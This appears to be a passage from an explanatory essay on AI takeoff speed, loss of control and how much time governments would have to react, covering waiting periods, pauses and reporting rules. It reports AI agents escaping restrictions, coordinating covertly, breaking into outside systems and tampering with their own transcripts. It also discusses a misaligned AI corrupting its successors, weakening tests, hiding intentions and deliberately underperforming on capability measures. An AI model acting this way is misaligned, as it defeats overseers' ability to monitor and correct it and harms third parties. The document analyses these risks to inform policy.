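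He accepts that governments could fit every data centre with an off switch and watch for danger, and he thinks this would make the world safer. But he expects that a superintelligence would hide the problem until it was too late to solve, and that it might have copied itself to other computers by then.

The comparison with evolution has a weakness, because engineers can do things with an AI that natural selection couldn't do with people, such as inspect the brain, test reactions to an invention like contraception before it exists, or stop and start again. Soares replies that developers who try to train out one bad tendency often get another. When xAI, Elon Musk's company, retrained its chatbot Grok to be less "woke", Grok began calling itself Hitler. Soares also points to his institute's attempts to describe, in simple mathematical models, an AI that would let people redirect it after a mistake,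 all of which turned out to have flaws. These failures are good evidence that the problem is hard, but they don't show that it is impossible to solve.

Yudkowsky and Soares's argument also requires that methods that work on weak AI fail on AI strong enough to take over. In the discussion of *a non review of if anyone builds it everyone dies*, a LessWrong post, one participant objected that a machine built in America usually works in Australia. Soares prefers to compare testing weak AI with putting a future dictator in charge of a small village for a week, where good behaviour is weak evidence about what the person will do with an army. He is right that the chance to take over matters a great deal to a system that already has goals that conflict with ours. A system without such goals would be more like the machine taken to Australia, so neither comparison shows which kind of system companies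 are building.

A Lawfare review finds the book's central thesis unproven because the book leaves three questions open: how hard it is to give AI the right goals, whether an AI with the wrong goals would succeed in overthrowing humanity, and what will happen before anyone builds a superhuman system. The online supplement, *Resources for Part II*, states that the book's story of how extinction might happen isn't a prediction. Yudkowsky and Soares give good reasons to think that a superintelligence with the wrong goals would be extremely dangerous, but they don't justify near-certainty that a superintelligence would have such goals.

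### From a lead of months to a decisive advantage

A takeover would require what Bostrom calls a decisive strategic advantage, a lead large enough to prevail over all opposition. Even a very large lead may not be enough. The United States was the only country with nuclear weapons from 1945 to 1949, yet it couldn't dictate terms to the Soviet Union.

Faster growth makes a lead of the same length more valuable. If two companies progress at the same steady rate and one is ahead, the leader's advantage is

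2^(lead ÷ doubling time)

With a lead of three months, this gives the following figures.

| Doubling time of effective computing power | Leader's advantage |
|---|---|
| 12 months | 1.2 times |
| 6 months | 1.4 times |
| 3 months | 2 times |
| 1 month | 8 times |
| 1 week | About 8,000 times |

The follower is always three months behind, but the leader makes more and more progress in those three months. Ord concludes that recursive self-improvement would make a winner-takes-all outcome more likely.

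Davidson and colleagues estimate that an 8,000-fold advantage would put the leader ahead by only about 1.3 times the advance from GPT-3 to GPT-4. That might be enough to outwit a rival's security team, but nobody knows whether it would be enough to defeat every government at once.

The leader also has to use its advantage before the follower catches up. If it designs a new weapon that takes a year to build, the follower will have nine months to respond after reaching the same level of AI. An attack on the follower's computers could start much sooner. The gap would shrink if the follower copied or stole the leader's methods, or if the leader's progress slowed near a ceiling.

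A decisive advantage could also belong to the people who control an AI. In a debate on the Limitless Podcast, Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher who co-wrote the scenario *AI 2027*, distinguished the risk that nobody controls the AI from the risk that very few people do. Making AI obedient reduces the first risk, but a company whose AI followed every order could still have power over everyone else.

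### Corrupted successors

An AI that builds its own successor may write the training code, produce much of the data and design the tests. Ord points out that a single misaligned AI could use this position to corrupt every later system. It could try to give the next system its own goals, or weaken the tests that would reveal a problem. The next system could then do the same, so retiring the original would no longer help.

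The risk builds up because later systems inherit the flaw. Suppose that each new generation has a 2% chance of introducing a corruption. If nobody ever finds one, the chance that the line is corrupted after 20 generations is

1 − 0.98²⁰ ≈ 33%

Suppose that inspectors examine every generation and remove half of all corruptions, old and new. The chance then settles at about 2%, however many generations follow. Even mediocre inspections therefore help a lot if people repeat them and the AI can't interfere. If the inspectors rely on tools that the corrupted system built, they may find nothing.

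A misaligned AI might also have an alignment problem of its own, because it could struggle to pass its goals on to its successor. Soares doubts that today's tangled AI systems could understand themselves any better than we understand them. But weakening a test is much easier than instilling a particular goal, and people could lose control of the successor whether or not it shares the earlier AI's goals.

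### Acceleration and loss of control can come apart

A perfectly obedient AI could drive a self-sustaining acceleration. People could choose the research goals, read the results and decide when to stop, even while the AI did all the work. But they would have to keep up with the results, which would get harder every month.

An acceleration confined to narrow capabilities might also leave AI with little political influence. But AI would probably get better at breaking into computers as it got better at AI research, because hacking is closer to programming than to politics, and a program can usually check at once whether an attempt has worked.

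People could also lose control without any acceleration. Soares said that self-improvement was "not central at all" to his argument, because an AI that people built by ordinary means would be just as dangerous if it were smarter than they are and had the wrong goals. Serious harm may not require superintelligence. In *Superintelligence is a Fairy Tale. But Chasing It Can Still Cause Harm*, the computer scientist Cal Newport argues that nobody knows how to build superintelligence, but he expects AI companies' reckless experiments with agents to cause a good deal of trouble online.

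Ord expects faster AI progress to leave safety research, careful thought inside companies and society's ability to respond further behind. Hastings-Woodhouse adds that some safety methods rely on a weaker model to supervise a stronger one, which becomes less practical as the gap between them grows. Anthropic accepts that full recursive self-improvement might make humans more likely to lose control.

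Some of the restrictions Ord lists could keep people in control during an acceleration, such as a limit on how much capability may rise each month and compulsory pauses when AI reaches certain levels. A company could then still let AI do most of its research, but would have to give people time to check each stage.

### Could many artificial geniuses escape control?

Kokotajlo calls an AI superintelligent if it is at least slightly better than the best humans at every task that matters, which is much closer to an artificial genius than to a god. He asks us to imagine a million aliens with these abilities landing on Earth and starting a colony whose population doubles every six months. He thinks they would outnumber us within a few years and become a rival species. They would need 13 doublings, or six and a half years, to pass 8 billion.

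All of these aliens could gain power in ways that human groups already use, such as earning money, hiring people, winning political allies, breaking into computer systems or making themselves too useful to remove. They wouldn't need an idea that people couldn't understand. Amodei also thought his country of geniuses might manage a takeover.

Unlike aliens with their own colony, artificial geniuses would depend on people for chips, electricity and repairs. If they killed the people who run the power stations, they would soon shut down. Kokotajlo therefore treats an economy of robots, mines and factories that could keep growing without people as a separate milestone from superintelligence, and guesses that it would come a little less than a year later. If Amodei is right about how long physical work takes, it could come much later. Until then, the AI systems would need help from some people,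 though not from everyone.

In the same debate, the Princeton computer scientist Arvind Narayanan replied that letting AI systems multiply and act unsupervised would be a choice that people don't have to make. He also objected to the idea of humans against AI, which assumes that all AI systems would work together. He wants developers to design AI systems so that the best defence against a malfunctioning AI is another AI.

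This defence is weaker when the systems are copies of the same model, because they may share a goal without having to agree on anything. Having one company's model watch another's would be safer, although models trained on much the same text could still share some flaws. Kokotajlo agreed that such checks were possible in principle, but predicted that companies in a hurry to automate their research wouldn't invest enough in them.

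### Control spread over many institutions

Narayanan and his colleague Sayash Kapoor set out the main alternative to Yudkowsky and Soares's view in *AI as Normal Technology* (Knight First Amendment Institute, 2025). They compare AI to electricity and the internet, which changed the world without becoming independent agents. They distinguish an AI's capability from its power, which depends on what people allow it to do. Their follow-up essay, *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology*, argues that many limits on an AI's power lie outside the system, so it can't remove them by improving its own design.

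On this view, banks, hospitals, schools and government agencies each decide what an AI may do in their own work, so no single company controls AI. These organisations also have reasons to be careful. Narayanan cited Air Canada, whose chatbot gave a customer wrong information. The customer sued, and the airline had to pay compensation. He expects this kind of legal liability to force organisations to find safe ways of using AI before they trust it with anything important.

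Narayanan and Kapoor also think people can keep an AI under control without giving it the right goals, and that this isn't particularly hard. They predict that AI won't do much better than trained teams of people at forecasting elections or at persuading people to act against their own interests. If they are right about persuasion, a hostile AI would lack one of its most important means of resisting control.

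Luuk's simulations support the idea that institutions can slow down a very capable AI. In one of them, two agents search for useful discoveries on a computer. One picks the best option 90% of the time and otherwise chooses at random, while the other picks the best option only 10% of the time. The better agent finishes 8.6 times as fast, but only 2.8 times as fast when some steps require approval, because both agents have to wait. Similarly, if one worker needs 10 days for a job and another needs 90, the first is nine times as fast, but only three times as fast if each must also wait 30 days for permission.

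However, the simulation treats approval only as a delay and leaves out the possibility that a clever system could trick or bypass the person who gives permission. Luuk also accepts that delays protect less against attacks that can take place entirely on computers, and proposes that some actions should deliberately require a physical step.

AI companies are the hardest case for Narayanan and Kapoor. They argue in their guide that risks arise when people deploy AI, not when they develop it. But a company that uses an AI to do its own research has already deployed it, and no bank or hospital has any say in how the company uses it. Narayanan named AI research as an exception to the limits he expects in most other work, because it is purely computational. Kapoor and Narayanan recount in *The AI-as-Normal-Technology view of loss-of-control incidents* (2026) that OpenAI's agents got past the company's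 restrictions several times in 2026 during its own evaluations, which outside institutions could not supervise.

Legal liability is also better at preventing repeated small failures than a single irreversible one. Air Canada could pay compensation and improve its chatbot, but nobody could sue after an AI takeover. *AI As Profoundly Abnormal Technology*, a reply from the AI Futures Project, the group behind *AI 2027*, disputes the claim that control is enough when the AI has the wrong goals.

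Narayanan and Kokotajlo disagree more about how soon danger might come than about what would be dangerous. Narayanan said that if AI capabilities sped up enormously and research on control didn't, we would be "in a bad place". Kokotajlo said he would be much more optimistic if superintelligence were another 15 years away. Narayanan and Kapoor's view is therefore quite convincing for a slow take-off, when hospitals and courts have time to learn from mistakes, but much less so if most of the change happens inside one company within a few months.

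### Losing control gradually

People could also give control away a little at a time, without any system escaping or winning a fight. Suppose they hand over a tenth of their remaining decisions to AI each year. After 20 years they make only 12% of them, and no single year stands out as the one in which they lost control. People have lost control if they can no longer change course when the results are bad, and this can happen even if the AI has no lead over its rivals, no sudden jump in capability and no hostile goals.

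Each handover may make sense on its own. A hospital saves money by letting AI plan its treatments, and its competitors feel they have to follow. Hastings-Woodhouse expects companies and countries to face great pressure to use AI wherever it raises productivity or profits. Kokotajlo expects governments to argue that China will use AI everywhere if they don't. In *AI 2027*, politicians and companies choose to give AI power because they are afraid of losing a race. Kokotajlo pointed out that the scenario doesn't describe an AI escaping.

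Narayanan agrees that this would be a disaster. If AI systems were running factories, owning wealth and exercising legal authority, he said, people would have "already lost", even if no catastrophe followed. But he thinks that voters can prevent this and that most organisations won't give up so much control for what he expects to be small gains in efficiency. Kokotajlo expects the gains in many fields to be massive. If they are, refusing them will be much harder than Narayanan suggests, because a hospital that keeps people in control will have to compete with one that treats patients for half the price.

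Even gradual loss of control may involve a threshold. A hospital's managers are still in charge if they could go back to human doctors within a week. They no longer have a real choice once training enough doctors would take five years and the hospital could survive only a month without AI, even if nothing unusual happened on the day this became true. A hospital, bank or power company can find out how close it is to this threshold by switching its AI off for a day and seeing what its staff can still do.

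## How much time would people have to react?

Reaction time is the interval between the first usable warning and the last moment when action would still work. It can be much shorter or longer than the take-off itself. If a take-off lasts ten years and nobody recognises it until the ninth year, people have about a year. If it lasts six months but a reliable sign appears three years before it starts, they have more than three years.

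A warning is usable only if somebody with the power to act receives it, believes it and knows what to do. Action works only if it takes effect before AI passes the control threshold. People are safe if the time between a usable warning and that threshold (the reaction time) is longer than the time a company or government needs to turn the warning into an effective measure (the response time).

Forecasters usually measure how long the take-off would last. Cotra (2026), in *Takeoff speeds rule everything around me*, suggests asking instead how many years of progress in fields such as batteries and robotics would fit into one calendar year. Both measures describe how quickly the world would change but leave out when a government would find out.

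### Why an early warning is worth so much

Scott Alexander's 2016 *Superintelligence FAQ* uses invented dates to show how the time to react shrinks. In his slow take-off, computers improve steadily from the level of a rat. In his moderate take-off, the village idiot, the average person and Einstein are close together in intelligence, as on Yudkowsky's scale, and computers pass all three within a few years.

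| Computers as clever as | Slow take-off | Moderate take-off |
|---|---|---|
| A chimpanzee | 2035 | 2035 |
| The village idiot | 2050 | 2050 |
| An average person | 2070 | 2054 |
| Einstein | 2120 | 2055 |
| Something as far above Einstein as he is above the village idiot | 2190 | 2060 |

In his fast take-off, AI goes from below the human level to above it in days or weeks.

Suppose people have to act before AI reaches Einstein's level. If they wait until it matches an average person, they have 50 years in the slow take-off and one year in the moderate one. If they start when it matches a chimpanzee, they have 85 and 20 years respectively. But the two histories are identical until 2050, so waiting to find out which one they were in would use up 15 of the 20 years in the moderate take-off.

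Real AI systems have become superhuman at some kinds of work while still poor at others. People will therefore not get the most obvious warning, a single year in which AI reaches the level of an average person.

A late alarm leaves especially little time to react when growth is exponential. Alexander imagines a colony on Mars that starts with 100 people and doubles every 20 years, on a planet with room for 10 billion. If the colonists start to worry once Mars is 75% full, about 523 years will have passed and about eight will remain. (Alexander gives 458 years and six, but his doubling time implies the longer figures.) If they had started to worry at 1% full, they would have had about 133 years.

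### What can happen in eighteen months

Suppose a response takes effect 18 months after the first warning. In that time, AI capability would double 1.5 times if it doubles every 12 months, 6 times if it doubles every 3 months, and 18 times if it doubles every month.

| Capability doubles every | Growth in six weeks | Growth in three months | Growth in 18 months |
|---|---|---|---|
| 12 months | 1.1 times | 1.2 times | About 3 times |
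| 3 months | 1.4 times | 2 times | 64 times |
| 1 month | 2.6 times | 8 times | About 262,000 times |

At the fastest pace, legislators would have to finish in about six and a half weeks to face no more change than they would in 18 months at the slowest pace.

These multiples are easier to interpret if "capability" means effective computing power, which grew roughly a thousandfold from GPT-3 to GPT-4. On a logarithmic scale, growth of 64 times is about 60% of that advance, and growth of 262,000 times is nearly two such advances. The largest figure is therefore less absurd than it looks, but many rules written for GPT-3 would be useless for a system well beyond GPT-4.

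The doubling time may also shrink while people are preparing their response. Chan and colleagues assume that software improvements currently double training efficiency every 4.5 months. Once AI does all the research, each doubling takes about 76% as long as the last, on their central estimates and with no other bottleneck. Efficiency would then double more than ten times in 18 months, growing over a thousandfold, compared with four doublings, or 16-fold growth, at a constant pace. Fewer than three of those doublings would happen in the first nine months, so legislators would by then have seen little sign of the growth to come.

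### How much progress could fit into a year?

Davidson and Tom Houlden estimated the odds of such an acceleration in a 2025 paper for Forethought, *How Quick and Big Would a Software Intelligence Explosion Be?* They considered only gains from better software, after AI had taken over all AI research. They gave about a 60% chance that more than three years of AI progress would happen in less than one year, and about a 20% chance of more than ten years' progress in that time. These estimates depend on how much automation speeds up research at first, the return to research and how far software is from its limits, all of which are partly guesses. If progress were ten times as fast, an 18-month response would span 15 years of progress at the earlier pace.

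William MacAskill and Fin Moorhouse, in *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion*, consider technology as a whole. They estimate that AI research effort could grow about 25-fold a year, because each year running a model of a given ability gets ten times cheaper and companies have 2.5 times as much computing power to run models. Human research effort grows by less than 5% a year. If these trends continue until AI contributes as much research as people do, they expect a century of technological progress in less than a decade. The 25-fold figure covers only thinking, so Amodei's point about waiting for experiments applies to their forecast too.

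To show how a take-off would affect decisions, MacAskill and Moorhouse imagine the last century happening ten times as fast. The Cuban Missile Crisis would have lasted 31 hours instead of 13 days. Robert F. Kennedy, who took part in the negotiations, later wrote that if the Americans had been forced to decide within 24 hours, they would probably have chosen a quite different and much riskier course. People wouldn't think any faster during a take-off, so MacAskill and Moorhouse also compare it to living through the century while awake for only an hour and forty minutes a day.

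*AI 2027* leaves people even less time. In the scenario, as Kokotajlo summarised it in *An Interview with the Herald of the Apocalypse* (Douthat, 2025), AI automates programming in early 2027 and does all the research at the leading American company by the third quarter. It takes about a year, possibly less, for AI to go from not very different from the systems of 2025 to better than the best humans at everything.

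The expected date has since moved roughly two years later and then most of the way back. By the time of that interview, in May 2025, Kokotajlo's own guess was already 2028. In September 2025 he told the interviewer Luisa Rodriguez that it was 2029, partly because METR's trial had shown that programmers overestimate how much AI speeds them up. But *AI Takeoff* (ronbodkin, 2026), a LessWrong post from November 2026, gives the AI Futures Project's latest median as July 2027 for AI that outperforms top experts at nearly all white-collar work. These forecasts refer to slightly different milestones.

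ronbodkin also shows how much can depend on one assumption. In a model based on the AI Futures Project's, top-expert AI arrives in June 2027 if AI gets better at judging which research has real value as quickly as it gets better at judging which results will hold up at a larger scale. If the first kind of judgement improves only a sixth as fast, the date moves to February 2029. That 20-month difference could decide whether an 18-month response came in time, and nobody has measured the assumption behind it.

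Mowshowitz (2026) reports in *Quickly, There's No Time* that Christiano, who long argued that take-off would be gradual, now thinks AI could take over within 6 to 12 months and wants companies to pause. If he is right, an 18-month response could come too late even if it started today.

### Who would see the warning first?

The most useful warnings will probably appear inside AI companies. In *AI 2027*, researchers at the leading company find signs that its AI is deceiving them, but only after AI has taken over the research. The public can't see what is happening. Kokotajlo told Rodriguez that it would be "unacceptable" for the public to learn of fully automated AI research six months late. If capability doubled every month, the AI would become 64 times as capable in that time.

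Signs that everyone can see, such as the economic growth in Christiano's test for a slow take-off, are likely to come later.

Yudkowsky doubts there will be a useful warning. In Yudkowsky and Christiano, he argues that an AI able to hide 95% of what it is doing would expect to get caught, so it would do nothing suspicious until it could hide everything, perhaps only two hours later. Its operators might see an earlier system avoiding actions they disliked and take this as a sign of good behaviour.

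At least one incident in 2026 is weak evidence against Yudkowsky's prediction. According to Chan and colleagues, about 1,200 OpenAI agents were supposed to work separately on tests of their hacking ability. Instead, they coordinated through a makeshift message board, got onto the internet without permission and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. They also tried to tamper with the transcripts of what they had done. They failed to hide their actions, so people got a warning well before AI was able to take over. The evidence is weak because OpenAI had given the agents hacking tasks, and because nobody would know about a system that had hidden successfully.

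Yudkowsky also argued that people might see a warning and still do very little. His example was Covid. Everyone could see it, but rich countries didn't rush to build more vaccine factories once they had secured most of their own doses. A race could even push governments to deregulate. Kokotajlo imagines AI systems telling an American president, while China is pressing ahead, that they could transform the economy in one year without regulations but would need ten with them. He expects the president to remove the regulations.

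### How quickly do institutions respond?

In June 2026 an OpenAI agent breached a data portal of Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme. *Australia plots AI crackdown after OpenAI's Medicare breach* (Information Age, November 2026) reports that the government did not find out until September. The prime minister called the direct effects minor but the incident "completely unacceptable". A three-month delay matters little if AI doubles in capability every year, but if it doubled every month, the latest system would be eight times as capable as the one involved in the breach by the time the government found out.

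Laws take longer. Transformer's *The strongest AI bills yet* (December 2026) describes a draft of the SAFE AI Act, which would place government evaluators inside AI companies and let the government require limits on how fast capabilities grow. Most of its measures would start 18 months after it became law. If Congress passed it in January 2027, they would start in July 2028, a year after the AI Futures Project's median date for top-expert AI. By early December 2026, Congress had passed none of the three main proposals to regulate frontier AI.

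People inside the companies have moved faster. *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), a July statement by 1,386 employees of frontier AI companies, asked the American government to support an international effort to develop tools for slowing down automated AI research. In September, Amodei (2026) wrote in *We Must Pace the Frontier* that AI had been advancing drastically faster since about the summer, and that capabilities should grow more slowly so that work on preventing risks could keep up. Anthropic announced its first delay in November, four months after the employees' statement.

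The time people need also depends on the kind of danger. Chan and colleagues point out that AI could speed up attack and defence about equally in computer security, because both happen mostly on computers. In biology, AI might design a virus and a vaccine in the same week. But the virus spreads by itself, while somebody has to manufacture the vaccine and give it to each person.

Governments can respond faster if they do the slow parts before a warning comes. Passing a law that lets an official pause AI research in a data centre may take two years, but using it might take a day. Chan and colleagues recommend preparing such powers and emergency plans in advance, because an intelligence explosion would move faster than normal policymaking.

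The drawback of acting quickly on early signs is that many of them will be false alarms. Suppose there is a 5% chance that an explosion begins in a given year. An alarm goes off in 90% of the years when one does begin, but also in 20% of the years when none does. When it goes off, the chance of a real explosion is

0.045 ÷ (0.045 + 0.19) ≈ 19%

A 19% chance may well justify a six-week pause in automated research, but it is a weak reason to shut down an industry permanently. Early responses therefore need to cause little disruption and be easy to reverse.

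### Six weeks or three days?

On 30 November 2026, Amodei announced that Anthropic had delayed pretraining its next model by at least six weeks, until January. The company wanted time to improve the model's alignment and protect its weights, the numbers that make up the trained model, from theft. *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (StanislavKrym, 2026) quotes Amodei calling the delay "very substantial" because leading American companies are rarely more than a few months apart. *Anthropic announces six-week delay for latest frontier model to address security* (Johnson, 2026) reports that he may extend the delay if progress on safety and security is unsatisfactory in January.

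The AI Futures Project's estimate sounds much less impressive. In its model, the delay postpones dangerous capabilities by a median of only two to three days, though the group thinks this figure is slightly too low (Lifland, 2026, *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"*).

The two figures measure different things. One training run starts six weeks late, but most of the research continues in the meantime. Anthropic's staff and its existing models can still test new algorithms, prepare better data and improve those models. When the training run starts in January, it can use everything they have learned.

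A rough calculation shows how six weeks can become a few days. If doing without the new model slows research by 6% for 42 days, the company loses

0.06 × 42 ≈ 2.5 days

of progress, and later advances come about 2.5 days late. The delay would cost a full six weeks only if all research stopped. The AI Futures Project's model is more detailed than this, but it likewise assumes that research continues.

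The true delay could be longer than two to three days. A reader of StanislavKrym's post noted that Anthropic was also moving a significant number of researchers from capabilities to safety, which should slow its progress further. Even a short delay could have a large benefit. Security staff at AI companies told Kokotajlo that the Chinese government had probably already penetrated their systems and could take what it wanted. If six weeks of work prevented the theft of a model, the company could keep a lead of several months and later use it to slow down.

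### Making each model wait

Amodei proposed a stronger measure in the same essay, *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026). For 60 to 90 days after training a significantly more capable model, a company would not be allowed to use it to improve future models, and a government agency could extend this waiting period. Anthropic will experiment with a 14-day version.

Research would continue with the previous model during the wait, so the time lost would be

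length of the wait × (1 − old research speed ÷ new research speed)

If a new model would make research twice as fast, waiting 60 days to use it delays research by 30 days. If it would make research only 10% faster, the delay is about five days. Waiting periods therefore delay research only slightly when progress is gradual, but much more when each model is a big improvement. Four such waits, each for a model that doubles the speed of research, would add up to a delay of 120 days.

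Lifland and Gould and Bostock (2026) estimated the delays more carefully in *A 60-day waiting period would delay ASI by only 126 days*. (ASI is artificial superintelligence.) The first two columns of estimates are Lifland's, and the last is Gould and Bostock's.

| Waiting period | Delay to full automation of AI research | Delay to automation of nearly all white-collar work | Delay to superintelligence |
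|---|---|---|---|
| 14 days | About 2 weeks | About 4 weeks | 37 days |
| 60 days | – | – | 126 days |
| 60–90 days | About 2 months | 3.5–5 months | – |

These estimates all come from the AI Futures Project's modelling, so they aren't independent. Lifland generously assumes that a 60-to-90-day rule would start in January 2027 and cover every small improvement to a model. If companies could avoid the rule by making many small upgrades, the delays would be shorter.

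Amodei calls the waiting period "a control rod that limits the speed of the AI automation loop". In effect, it would set a legal minimum for the generation time. With a 60-day minimum, at most about six rounds of improvement would fit into a year, which rules out singular growth but still allows very fast growth. Six rounds would multiply capability by 64 if each round doubled it, and by a million if each increased it tenfold.

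The mathematician Olle Häggström considers Anthropic's 14-day wait hopelessly inadequate. In *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier* (Häggström, 2026), he assumes that once runaway self-improvement starts, it would take only six more generations of models to reach a dangerous level. Six 14-day waits total 84 days, and the actual delay would be shorter because research would continue during each wait. Lifland calls the 14-day rule "non-negligible" and useful practice for a longer one.

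Other proposals would change what happens during the wait. *Delaying Internal Deployments Until After X Days of Safety Testing* (annawang, 2026) suggests that a company send an auditor a digital fingerprint of each version of a model. The company could then use that version only for safety tests for 10 days, or perhaps eventually 90. It could continue training the model during the wait, because a ban on training would encourage companies to submit fewer versions for testing. *Anthropic & OpenAI should release their secret internal models* (Dwarkesh Patel, 2026) proposes requiring a company to release each model to the public for at least 90 days before using it to build a successor. Millions of users might notice problems that the company's tests had missed, which would warn the public sooner. However, people would also get earlier access to any model that could help them attack computer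 systems or make weapons.

### Reporting and speed limits

Ord's proposal that companies report the length of their training runs would give governments a warning that doesn't depend on economic statistics. But training runs might get shorter either because research was accelerating or because a company had decided to train smaller models, so officials would also need the indicators that Chan and colleagues propose, such as the share of research that AI does.

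Reports also take time to write and read. Chan and colleagues note that current reporting rules either don't adequately cover how companies use AI in their own research or don't specify what to measure. They suggest placing independent auditors inside some companies, much as American nuclear regulators keep inspectors at power plants. An inspector who sees a problem can tell the government the same day. Anthropic has begun working with evaluators who have similar access to its employees'.

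Governments could also limit how much capability may rise in a given period. Even a limit of 10% a month would let capability more than triple in a year. The limit would need an agreed measure of capability, and one such measure, the time horizon, varies enormously depending on how the AI is compared with people. A company could choose tests that made its progress look slow, or its AI could deliberately do badly on them.

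Chan and colleagues want governments to consider such limits, but warn that a badly designed one could let a government slow down every company except its favourite. Slower progress also means that some people die before a cure is found. Amodei writes that his father died of a disease that became curable a few years later.

### How much extra time would be enough?

People disagree about how much to slow down partly because they disagree about how long it will take to make AI safe. Gould and Bostock quote Amodei as saying that even "an extra year or two" could greatly reduce the risk. They estimate that the 60-day waiting period would provide about a third of an extra year, so it isn't enough even on Amodei's view.

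Lifland thinks making the risk very small would take many years. The United States is nowhere near that far ahead of China, so it couldn't gain that much time by slowing down alone, and he thinks an international agreement is probably necessary. He would pause AI research as soon as possible and try very hard to negotiate an agreement. Axios' *First look* (2026) reports that the AI Futures Project wants to delay superintelligence until 2040. Amodei thinks a pause is infeasible and undesirable, because authoritarian states might build powerful AI first and because he believes companies can build it safely.

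An agreement with China would have to work without much trust, because either side could hide a data centre. Kokotajlo thinks it would be relatively easy to track where most advanced chips are and whether they are switched on, but that more research is probably needed before inspectors could tell whether the chips are training a new model or running an old one, and still more before they could do so without exposing state secrets. If that research takes five years, two years' warning will be enough only if the research began at least three years before the warning.
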